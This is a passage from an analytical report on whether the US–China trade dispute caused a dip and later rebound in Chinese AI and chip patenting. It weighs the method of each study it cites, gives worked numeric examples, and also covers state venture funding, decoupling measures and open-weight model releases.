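Fang and colleagues note that the US patent office has granted fewer patents since 2020, both in AI and in other fields. Patents granted to American owners fell from a peak of 179,000 in 2019 to 152,000 in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026). Tariffs are unlikely to be the main cause, because patents granted to American businesses fell by 15% between 2019 and 2022, while Zhang's estimates imply that the 2018 tariffs reduced firms' applications by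 only 1% to 2%. Slower examination during the pandemic could also have reduced grants without any change in invention.

National patent totals are an even poorer measure of the tariffs' effect in AI than in other fields, because the organisations that patent the most sell few tariffed goods to the United States. According to Fang and colleagues, the ten largest owners of Chinese AI patents are five universities, the electricity company State Grid, the internet companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, and Huawei. Only Huawei is mainly a manufacturer, and American sanctions hit it at about the same time as the tariffs. China largely left American chips out of its retaliation, so the dispute did not make them much more expensive for these organisations. The tariffs could still have hurt smaller companies that put AI into cameras, drones or household appliances for American customers, but this would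 hardly show in a national total.

The totals for each country also include patents owned by foreign companies. Canon, Samsung and Sony are among the ten largest owners of American AI patents, and Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest owners of Chinese patents on language processing. The National Science Board avoids this by sorting inventions by where the inventors live, and it counts each invention once even if several countries grant patents on it. By its narrower definition of AI, inventors worldwide received first patents on about 110,000 AI inventions in 2024, of which 7,600 came from the United States. China's share had passed half by 2022. Growth had sped up in the years just before the pandemic, when any dip caused by the tariffs should have begun.

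### Are China's AI patents valuable, and whose work do they build on?

Patent counts don't measure value, so Fang and colleagues estimated it from share prices. If a company is worth 10 billion yuan and its shares rise by 0.1% more than expected when it receives a patent, investors seem to value the patent at roughly 10 million yuan. The full method also allows for ordinary price fluctuations. In both countries, AI patents were worth more on average than other patents, especially in fields such as language processing. American patents were worth more than Chinese ones.

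This makes it unlikely that Chinese companies filed AI patents only to collect subsidies. But the same 0.1% rise is worth more at a larger company, so AI patents may look valuable partly because large companies own them. The method also can't value the patents of universities, which have no shares.

Private Chinese companies favour other private companies when citing patents. On Fang and colleagues' index, which adjusts for how many patents each group owns, private companies score 0.467 for citing other private companies, 0.321 for state-owned firms and 0.212 for universities. A company with no preference would score 0.333 for each. Fang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that private companies build more on the work of universities and state-owned firms than on that of other private companies, and the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China Leads the World in AI Patents*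 repeats the claim. This is true only if the scores for universities and state-owned firms are added together. The scores do show that private companies make some use of state research.

To measure how much Chinese AI patents build on American ones, Fang and colleagues compare two citation rates:

$$p = \frac{n_{US}/x_{US}}{n_{CN}/x_{CN}}$$

Here $n_{US}$ and $n_{CN}$ are the numbers of citations that Chinese AI patents make to American and Chinese patents in a year, and $x_{US}$ and $x_{CN}$ are the numbers of earlier patents available to cite. A reverse index covers American patents. Both indices have risen since about 2005, with no sign of the two countries separating. Compared with other patents from the same country, Chinese AI patents cite American work more intensively, while American AI patents cite Chinese work less intensively.

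But the index can rise even when Chinese inventors rely less on American patents. Suppose they make 300 citations to a stock of 6 million American patents and 600 to a stock of 3 million Chinese ones. The rates are 50 and 200 citations per million patents, so $p = 50/200 = 0.25$. If the Chinese stock then doubles while citations to it rise only to 900, the Chinese rate falls to 150 and $p$ rises to 0.33, even though the American share of citations drops from a third to a quarter. China's stock of patents has grown very quickly, which could explain part of the increase in the index.

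Using a different measure, however, Han, Jiang and Mei found that technological links between the two countries strengthened in the early 2000s but have weakened recently. Their study covered all technologies, not only AI. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* argues that China depends less on foreign science than it used to. Chinese AI inventors could well be using more Chinese science while still improving on American inventions.

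### Chip patents

American tariffs have applied to Chinese chips since 2018, but a Chinese chip-maker can have little direct exposure to them. If it makes chips for an American company and delivers them to an assembly plant in China, the chips enter the United States only inside finished products. The tariff therefore depends on the product, and the 2018–2019 rounds imposed no tariffs on phones or most computers.

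The available counts come from different sources and measure different things. China Daily's *China takes lead in global semiconductor patent applications* (2023) and Tom's Hardware's *China semiconductor patent applications skyrocket amid US export restrictions* report patent application figures from Mathys & Squire, a European law firm. NCSES's *USPTO utility patents granted in semiconductors, by selected country or economy* (2024), from the US government's science statistics centre, covers only patents granted in the United States.

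| Source | Period | What it counts | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Daily | Year to September 2022 | Applications | 69,190 | About 38,000 | Not given |
| Tom's Hardware | Year to March 2024 | Applications | 80,892 | Up 42% on the year before | Not given |
| NCSES | 2022 | Patents granted by the US office | Not given | 2,165 | 3,674 |
| National Science Board | 2024 | Inventions with a first patent | About 44,000 | About 21,000 | Not given |

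ITIF (2024) adds that China filed twice as many chip patent applications as the United States in 2021–2022. China's chip industry spent 7.6% of its sales on research, compared with 18.8% for the US industry. But American inventors received 70% more of the chip patents granted in the United States in 2022 than Chinese inventors did. Companies are most likely to file in their home country, so a worldwide count favours the country whose firms file the most domestic patents.

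None of these figures can show whether applications dipped in 2019. World applications rose by 59% in the five years to September 2022, from about 43,500. That increase could have come from steady growth of 9.7% a year, or from growth of 10% in the first year, a fall of 10% in the second, and growth of 17% in each of the last three. The 42% jump in China came much later, after the American chip controls of October 2022 and during the AI boom, so it is poor evidence of a rebound from the 2018 tariffs.

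According to DIGITIMES, the Chinese memory-chip makers Yangtze Memory Technologies and ChangXin Memory Technologies have filed many more patents in both China and the United States since the dispute began in 2018. However, both companies were founded in 2016 and would probably have filed more as they grew, even without the tariffs.

Patenting across all technologies did dip in 2019. *Patents Highlights*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, reports that applications worldwide fell by 3% that year and then rose for four years. The following year's edition describes 2024 as China's fifth consecutive year of growth, which means that Chinese applications did not grow in 2019. This pattern appears to fit the dip-and-rebound account, but the figures cover all applicants, including those that never exported, and changes in China's patent subsidies could have produced the same pattern.

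Any chart of Chinese applications also has to account for a change in the counting rules. WIPO's *Patents* (2018) explains that China's patent office counted every application it received until 2016, but from 2017 counted only those whose applicants had paid the fee. Applications grew by 14.2% in 2017 under the new rule. A chart that joins the old figures to the new ones would understate that growth and make the weakness appear to begin before the tariffs.

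Patent quality shows no sign of collapse either. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) examined Chinese patents in technologies that the US Defense Department considers critical. On four measures based on the patents' wording, it found no decline in quality relative to American patents as the number of Chinese patents grew. *China's Critical Technology Surge* (Portulans Institute, 2025) describes a count of "radical novelties", patents that resemble nothing earlier and that at least five later patents imitate. By that count, China ranks second to the United States in both AI and chips, and the gap is narrowing. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found that Chinese inventors imitate new foreign patents almost as fast as Americans do, even in fields under strict export controls.

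The share of chip patents ranked among the 1% most cited was lower in 2021 than in 2010 for China, the United States and Japan, according to the National Science Board. The tariffs are only one of many possible reasons for a change over those 11 years.

### Fewer patents in each other's countries

A company that wants patent protection in both China and the United States has to apply in both countries. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used these foreign applications to measure how knowledge moves between the two countries in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*. They counted monthly applications from 2015 to 2020 in about 39,000 narrow technical fields. Across all fields, American applications in China fell by about 5% after January 2018, while Chinese applications in the United States hardly changed.

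Yang and colleagues then looked for fields with larger changes. Their method estimates a separate change for each field and sorts similar fields into three groups. In one group, covering 12% of all fields, American applications in China fell sharply. In a partly different group, covering 9%, Chinese applications in the United States fell sharply. These are the "affected" fields, which were identified by their changes in patent applications rather than from a list of technologies that the US government had restricted.

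The effect was measured with a triple comparison: between the periods before and after January 2018, between affected and other fields, and between American and other foreign applicants. The invented figures below show how this works for applications in China.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected fields, American applicants | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Affected fields, other foreign applicants | 100 | 110 | +10 |
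| Other fields, American applicants | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| Other fields, other foreign applicants | 100 | 115 | +15 |

American applicants fell 40 behind other foreigners in the affected fields and 10 behind in the other fields. The smaller gap suggests that they were losing interest in China generally, so the estimated effect specific to the affected fields is the difference, −30. For Chinese applications abroad, Yang and colleagues compared the US patent office with the European office and WIPO.

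One study found that American patent applications in China fell by about 40% in the affected fields and stayed down for the 20 months it covered. Chinese applications in the United States fell by about 30%, then by a further 10% over those 20 months. That period ends around September 2019, so it is too short to show a rebound.

The size of the fall is uncertain. Estimates for American applications range from 12% to 90%, depending on the statistical method. Yang and colleagues treat changes in logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates large falls. A change of −0.42 in the logarithm is a fall of about 34%, not 42%. Because the average field received less than one American application a month, they also add one to every count in some calculations, the same practice that distorted the European results on Chinese imports.

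A more serious problem is that they chose the affected fields because applications had fallen there. Even if applications merely fluctuated at random, sorting the fields by how much they changed would produce one group with a large fall and another with a large rise. They did find a group in which American applications rose sharply. As a check, they picked fields at random and found no effect, but this does not repeat the sorting that could create a false effect. A better check would be to pretend that the dispute began in January 2017 and sort the fields again.

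The study's starting date is also early for a study of tariffs on China, since the first Section 301 tariff came six months later. The study measures the combined effect of all the changes from 2018 on, including investment rules and sanctions.

Even if the fall is real, it does not mean that companies invented less. Under international rules, a company normally has 12 months after its first application to file in other countries, so many American applications in China in early 2018 would have covered inventions that already existed. A company that expects to sell less in China has less reason to pay for a patent there, but it can still keep its patent at home. Yang and colleagues' figures support this reading. In the fields where American applications in China fell, Chinese applicants filed 0.5% to 3.5% more at home than in other fields.

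The case is less clear for Chinese patent applications abroad. In fields where applications fell in the United States, they also fell in Europe and at WIPO, though by less. Yang and colleagues suggest a market-size effect among firms focused on American customers. Firms may also have had less money for foreign filings, which are expensive.

The study has limited relevance to AI and chips. The industries it singles out include new energy, electric vehicles, aviation equipment, information networks and internet software. AI could be part of the software and network fields, but semiconductors are not among the industries singled out.

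### When progress appears as released models

Much recent Chinese progress in AI has reached the public as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A company can release such a model without applying for a patent. Alibaba released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules.

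*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* argues that American restrictions encouraged this openness, because models that run locally are worth more to developers who might lose access to foreign ones. It examines four events between August 2022 and December 2024, none of them a tariff: the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip production, and three rounds of export controls. Around these events, weekly copying of language-model projects on GitHub rose by 143 copies per 1,000 projects among developers in China and by 12 among those in the United States.

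The gap may come largely from how the study locates developers. It assigns every copy made up to hour 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States, so China gets 18 of the 24 hours. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time, so those 18 hours also include the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. Growing interest in AI anywhere in the world would raise the "Chinese" figure more than the American one.

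The study found that researchers at American companies mention Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers, but American patents hardly ever do, although they often name American models such as Llama and ChatGPT. The study suggests that lawyers avoid naming Chinese technology. Publication delays may also contribute, since the best-known DeepSeek models appeared only around the start of 2025. Either way, a researcher who relied on patents would conclude that Chinese models had almost no influence on American companies.

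Patents also don't measure what happens to a model after its release. The study compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted from open models. The best of the adapted versions often matched or beat the originals on standard tests, especially when the models were small. Few of those developers are likely to have patented their improvements.

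Patent counts miss advances that companies keep secret. The National Science Board notes that American companies consider trade secrets more important than patents for protecting their ideas, and that some patents serve mainly to block rivals. Research papers record some of the work that patents miss. By 2024 China produced 44% of the world's research papers on semiconductors, according to NCSES's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026). But papers miss advances too, because chip-makers have little reason to publish their best manufacturing methods.

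Open models can't help show whether the tariffs caused a dip, because most of the important Chinese ones appeared after 2022 and there is no comparable record from before 2018.

### What would a proper test look like?

Growth in China's AI patents contradicts the simplest version of the claim, that the national total fell and then recovered. But firms exposed to the tariffs may still have fallen behind and then caught up.

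Researchers already have most of the data needed to test how the tariffs affected AI and semiconductor patenting. Fang and colleagues' classifier can identify AI patents, and the patent records include application dates. Ma and colleagues have measured listed companies' exposure to the tariffs, though their main estimates combine all technologies. Researchers could link these data to compare AI patent applications at more and less exposed firms for each year from 2014 to at least 2021. Semiconductor patents are easier to identify because the international patent classification covers them directly.

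The hardest part would be finding enough suitable firms. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba are listed outside mainland China, Huawei is not listed at all, and universities have no tariff exposure. The remaining firms would mostly be manufacturers that use AI in their products, so the result would describe them rather than the developers of the leading models. In chips, many exposed firms also faced export controls or gained Chinese customers who could no longer rely on American suppliers. With only a few dozen such firms, a researcher might not be able to separate these effects from those of the tariffs.

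## Did the trade dispute cause China's later growth in research and patents?

The trade dispute probably caused only a small part of China's later growth in research and patents. China's research spending was growing by more than 10% a year before the first tariff and continued at a similar rate afterwards. Most of the government programmes behind that growth also predate the dispute. The tariffs did affect which firms received some of the government's money, and startups in the affected industries filed more patents than other startups. But Chinese firms can file more patents without becoming more productive, so a rise in patents alone would not show that they had recovered from the dispute.

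### National research spending and patents

Most of China's catching up with the United States came before the trade dispute. China's share of the world's research spending rose from 4.5% in 2000 to 23.3% in 2017, while the American share fell from 36.4% to 25.6%. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2020) cites these United Nations figures, which are adjusted for price differences between countries. China also overtook the United States in yearly patents in 2015.

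Official Chinese statistics show little change in the growth of research spending around 2018. According to China's National Bureau of Statistics, spending was 1.30 trillion yuan in 2014, 1.76 trillion in 2017, 2.80 trillion in 2021 and about 3.6 trillion in 2024. It grew 10.6% a year before the dispute, 12.3% a year over the next four years, and about 9% a year after that. If spending had kept growing at 10.6% a year after 2017, it would have reached 2.63 trillion yuan in 2021 and 3.56 trillion in 2024. The actual total was about 6% above that trend in 2021 and close to it again in 2024.

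Even the 6% may have little to do with tariffs. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and factory prices rose unusually fast in 2021. From 2018 the government also let most firms deduct 175% of their research costs from taxable profits, up from 150%, which gave them a reason to do more research or simply to report more of it.

Applications for invention patents at China's patent office fell from 1.54 million in 2018 to 1.40 million in 2019, then recovered to 1.59 million in 2021, by WIPO's count. By 2024 they had reached about 1.8 million. Research spending grew by more than 12% in 2019, so the 9% fall in applications that year most likely happened because applicants changed what they filed. WIPO linked the fall to a government drive to improve the quality of applications.

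Local governments had long paid firms and universities to file patents. In January 2021 the patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by that June, and to end subsidies for granted patents by 2025. This should have reduced patent filings in the same years that exposed firms might have been recovering. Because applications grew anyway, useful invention may have grown faster than total applications. The change could also distort comparisons between firms if exporters had relied on these payments more or less than other firms.

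Two worldwide changes happened in the same years. During the pandemic, people in rich countries bought many Chinese electronics, which gave exporters more money for research in 2020 and 2021. Interest in AI was growing everywhere, and Fang and colleagues describe American and Chinese AI patenting as converging in scale and direction. A Chinese manufacturer that filed more AI patents in 2021 may only have been following this worldwide trend, not responding to the trade dispute.

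### Government support before and after the tariffs

A programme that began before 2018 can't be a response to the tariffs, although the government may have expanded it because of them.

| Programme | Start | Could it be a response to the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Government guidance funds, which invest public money alongside private money | From 2006 | No |
| Strategic Emerging Industries, support for seven high-tech sectors | 2012 | No |
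| National chip fund, first round | 2014 | No |
| Made in China 2025 | 2015 | No |
| National plan for AI | 2017 | No |
| Shanghai stock market for technology companies | July 2019 | Possibly |
| National chip fund, second round | 2019 | Partly, but fundraising had begun before the first tariff |
| National chip fund, third round | 2024 | Possibly, though more likely to the chip controls of 2022 |

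By the end of 2018, the more than 1,600 guidance funds alone had total capital of over 4 trillion yuan, according to *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022). That is about twice what the whole country spent on research that year, although the funds were meant to invest their capital over many years and in much more than research.

The dispute could have affected even programs that began before it, because a government can redirect money it has already set aside. Chen and colleagues describe a state fund for advanced manufacturing that opened in 2016. In 2017 and the first half of 2018, the fund put 80% of its manufacturing investments into chemicals and medicines. From the third quarter of 2018, when the first tariffs took effect, it shifted to electric motors and industrial machinery, which the tariffs covered. The dispute may well have caused that shift. If so, the dispute helped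 machinery firms at the expense of drug firms, without adding to the fund's total.

It is also unclear how much the older programmes increased innovation. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found that firms covered by the Strategic Emerging Industries policy gained cash flow and market value, but their innovation and productivity did not improve. Its January 2022 draft had found fewer patents and higher productivity among the covered firms that received large subsidies. Since the results changed this much between versions, they are weak evidence that industrial policy caused the growth in patents. The growth began before the dispute, but that timing doesn't show that any particular programme caused it.

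### State venture capital and startups

The best evidence on how state support changed during the dispute comes from venture capital, the money investment funds put into young companies in return for shares. Chen and colleagues followed 5,518 funds that invested in Chinese manufacturing, and 5,202 companies those funds had backed, until the end of 2019. They counted a fund as a state fund if the government held at least 20% of it.

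They measured how heavily the American tariffs fell on each industry's total exports:

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\sum_j \tau_j\,X_j^{US}}{\sum_j X_j^{World}}$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the new tariff on product $j$, and $X_j^{US}$ and $X_j^{World}$ are China's 2017 exports of that product to the United States and to the world. An industry that sends a fifth of its exports to the United States, all taxed at an extra 25%, has an exposure of 5%. Chen and colleagues then split the industries into a more exposed and a less exposed half.

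From the third quarter of 2018, private funds became about 2 percentage points less likely to invest in the more exposed industries in a given quarter, relative to the less exposed ones. This is a large drop, since the average chance across all funds was only about 3%. For state funds, the chance fell by no more than 0.6 points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

State funds did not have better prospects than private funds. After the tariffs, a fund's chance of selling its shares through a stock market listing fell by about 2.5 percentage points in the exposed industries, and the drop was about the same for state and private funds. Chen and colleagues also found that private managers running state money behaved much like government managers, and that state funds with a record of successful listings kept investing too. They conclude that state funds were following government policy,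 rather than using special access or overlooking the risk.

But state funds made fewer first investments in exposed industries, while keeping up their investments in companies that already had backing. They also favoured companies with more patents. In exposed industries, a startup with twice as many recent patent applications was 3.6 percentage points more likely to receive further state money, an increase equal to about a third of the average chance.

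Startups seem to have responded by filing patents:

| Comparison after the tariffs began | Patent applications |
|---|---|
| Startups in more exposed industries, compared with less exposed ones | +6.7% |
| Additional effect of more local state money (one standard deviation) | +3.6% |
| The same, only startups with private backing | +5.4% |
| The same, only startups with state backing | No clear effect |

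Chen and colleagues suggest that private money became scarce, so startups competed for state money and used patents to show investors what they could do. This would explain why local state money mattered most to startups that had not yet received any. The effect came from local government funds, the same funds that favoured startups with more patents.

The evidence on local state money is stronger than the 6.7% figure. Chen and colleagues measured this money in 2013–2016, so the tariffs can't have caused it, and they adjusted for each area's total venture capital. Areas with many state funds may still have differed in other ways, such as paying more for patents.

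The 6.7% could partly reflect older industrial policy. Of the eight industries that Chen and colleagues link to Made in China 2025, six were in the more exposed half. Investment had followed similar trends in both halves since early 2017. For patents, however, the study has only one period before the tariffs and one after, so it can't show whether startups in the favoured industries were already pulling ahead. The patent data also come from grant records, which leave out applications still under examination. If examiners worked faster in favoured industries, the exposed startups would appear to have filed more.

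The increase appeared within 18 months, too soon for much of it to have come from new research. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the patents may have little economic value.

Chen and colleagues' result is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that exposed listed companies fell behind. Chen and colleagues compare whole industries, and many of their startups may never have sold to American customers. Such a startup could gain from state support or from rivals' troubles without first losing sales, in which case its extra patents would not be a rebound.

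### Why more patents need not mean a recovery

Han and colleagues studied what happens to Chinese firms when the two countries' technologies grow apart. They use the citation index that Fang and colleagues later applied to AI patents. If $p_{CN}$ is that index for Chinese patents and $p_{US}$ is the reverse index for American ones, then

$$\text{decoupling} = 1 - \frac{p_{CN}+p_{US}}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{dependence} = p_{CN} - p_{US}$$

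Decoupling is 1 if the two countries never cite each other's patents, and 0 if inventors in both cite the other country's patents as readily as their own. For example, if Chinese inventors cite US patents 10% as readily as Chinese ones, and US inventors cite Chinese patents 4% as readily as US ones, decoupling is 0.93 and Chinese dependence is 0.06, close to the averages in the study.

By this measure, the two countries' technologies became steadily more connected after 2000. China's one-sided dependence on American technology rose until 2009 and then declined. The draft reports signs of new separation from 2018, but two years were too few to establish a trend.

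Han and colleagues then followed listed Chinese firms from 2007 to 2019 and compared their results as decoupling rose or fell in their main technical field. They give the effects of a rise of 0.0685, enough to undo the whole increase in integration since 2000:

| Outcome for Chinese firms | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications later granted | +13.1% | After one year |
| Citations per patent | No clear change | After one to three years |
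| Productivity | −2.1% | After two to three years |
| Market value relative to book value | About −5% | After two to three years |

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026), a summary of the published study, reports that profits also fell. Han, Jiang and Mei call this "reinventing the wheel". For example, a machine maker that can no longer buy an American motor controller might develop its own, file ten patents on it, and end up with the same machine at a higher cost. It would have a higher patent count than before but lower profits.

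The firms in the draft filed about four patents a year on average, so a 13.1% increase is roughly half a patent a year. For a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, a 2.1% loss of productivity means about 21 million yuan less output a year from the same workers and equipment. The extra patents would have to be very valuable to make up for that loss.

These are associations, and growth in Chinese patenting could be causing decoupling instead. In the draft, fields where China's patent office granted more patents became more decoupled the following year. A fast-growing Chinese field could therefore show more of both even if decoupling did not encourage invention. The data end in 2019, so they cover the effects of decoupling in general but very little of the dispute itself.

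If the results apply to the dispute, they suggest that patents rise first and productivity falls later, which is the opposite order from a dip and rebound. The extra patenting mostly disappeared after two years. When a field became more decoupled, it tended to become more dependent on American technology two years later. Han and colleagues suggest that firms cut off from foreign ideas fall behind when the next wave of technology arrives, and then have to import it.

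### Can government support for AI cause a dip?

Patents could also fall temporarily without any tariffs if government support encourages inventors to try riskier projects. In *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues examined this possibility using AI patents from 2006 to 2019 and government AI policies in 42 countries. They compared inventors in countries that had introduced a national AI policy with inventors in countries that had not yet.

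After a country's first policy, its inventors filed 9.1% fewer AI patents a year than if they had followed the other inventors' trend. Their filings still grew, but more slowly. Their patents were less similar to recent ones, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of novelty. Novel patents were more likely to receive no citations, but also more likely to be among the most cited.

In their model, an inventor can choose a safe project, which always yields one patent and earns $w$, or a radical one. The radical project costs $c$, attracts a government grant $G$, and earns $V$ if it succeeds. An inventor whose chance of success is $p$ chooses the radical project when

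$$p \ge p^* = \frac{w+c-G}{V}$$

This example uses hypothetical values of $w=1$, $c=0.5$ and $V=5$, with inventors' chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. It also assumes that a radical success advances technology ten times as much as a safe one.

| | No grant | Grant of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of success at which inventors take the risk | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of inventors on radical projects | 40% | 60% |
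| Patents per inventor | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Technological progress per inventor | 2.2 | 2.5 |

In this example, the grant lowers the number of patents by a fifth, yet technology advances faster. The number of patents does not recover while the grant continues. A rebound would require another factor, such as long projects that eventually produce many patents at once.

Liu and colleagues' data show no recovery from the decline, though they call it temporary. The gap grew from 3% in the year of the policy to 8% a year later, 12% after two years and 15% from the third year on. It might close when slow projects finish, but Liu and colleagues also suggest that the government may have chosen the wrong projects. Before the first American AI policy in 2011, AI patents with US government funding were 6 percentage points more likely than others to be among the 10% most cited. Afterwards the advantage was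 about 1 point.

The gap may also not be due to AI policy. Liu and colleagues looked at patents unrelated to AI, which an AI policy should hardly affect. Those also fell by about 9%, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Countries that adopted AI policies may have had slower growth in patenting of every kind. China's growth may also have contributed to the gap. Its AI plan dates from 2017, and if that was its first policy in the data, Chinese inventors were still in the comparison group when American inventors were already in the affected group, and Chinese patenting was growing very quickly at the time.

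Liu and colleagues give no separate estimate for China. The Chinese plan began in 2017, the year exposed firms started to fall behind in Ma and colleagues' data. But the plan applied to firms throughout the country, so it could explain that gap only if it changed research at exposed firms more than at others. The theory that risky projects produce a dip and then a rebound remains reasonable, but there is no evidence yet for the rebound.

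### Lasting losses from divided trade

Trade conflict could also slow innovation for decades. Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, modelled a world that splits into a Western and an Eastern bloc, and calculated the effects by 2040. In one version, trade between the blocs becomes prohibitively expensive, and in another, tariffs between them rise by 32 percentage points. Welfare, roughly what people can afford to consume, falls by up to 12% in some regions, with the largest losses in poorer ones. If the split affects only trade in electronics, the losses are between 0.4% and 1.9%.

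These losses are much larger than in models where technology stays fixed, because Góes and Bekkers assume that firms learn from the suppliers of the goods they buy. A manager studies a purchased part for one period and may then combine the lesson with an original idea. For one industry in two countries, leaving out constants, the home country's technology improves each period by

$$m^{1-\beta}\lambda_f^{\beta} + (1-m)^{1-\beta}\lambda_h^{\beta}$$

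where $m$ is the share of parts that come from abroad, $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_h$ are the foreign and home levels of technology, and $\beta$ is how much new ideas owe to existing ones. Suppose foreign technology is four times as good and $\beta$ is 0.5. With 40% of parts imported, the improvement is 2.04. It falls to 1.58 with 10% imported, and to 1 with none.

The loss builds up for as long as trade stays divided, because each period's improvement is smaller than it would have been. The model can't produce a rebound like the one in the dip-and-rebound account, because its firms don't decide how much to spend on research and its governments don't subsidise research. Its firms also can't learn from foreign patents, scientific papers, returning engineers or downloaded AI models. Góes and Bekkers set the strength of learning so that the model would reproduce past economic growth, so they may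 attribute to trade some growth that had other causes, such as better education.

If Góes and Bekkers are right that firms learn from their suppliers, export controls should do more lasting harm to Chinese technology than American tariffs, because under tariffs Chinese firms can keep buying American parts and learning from them.
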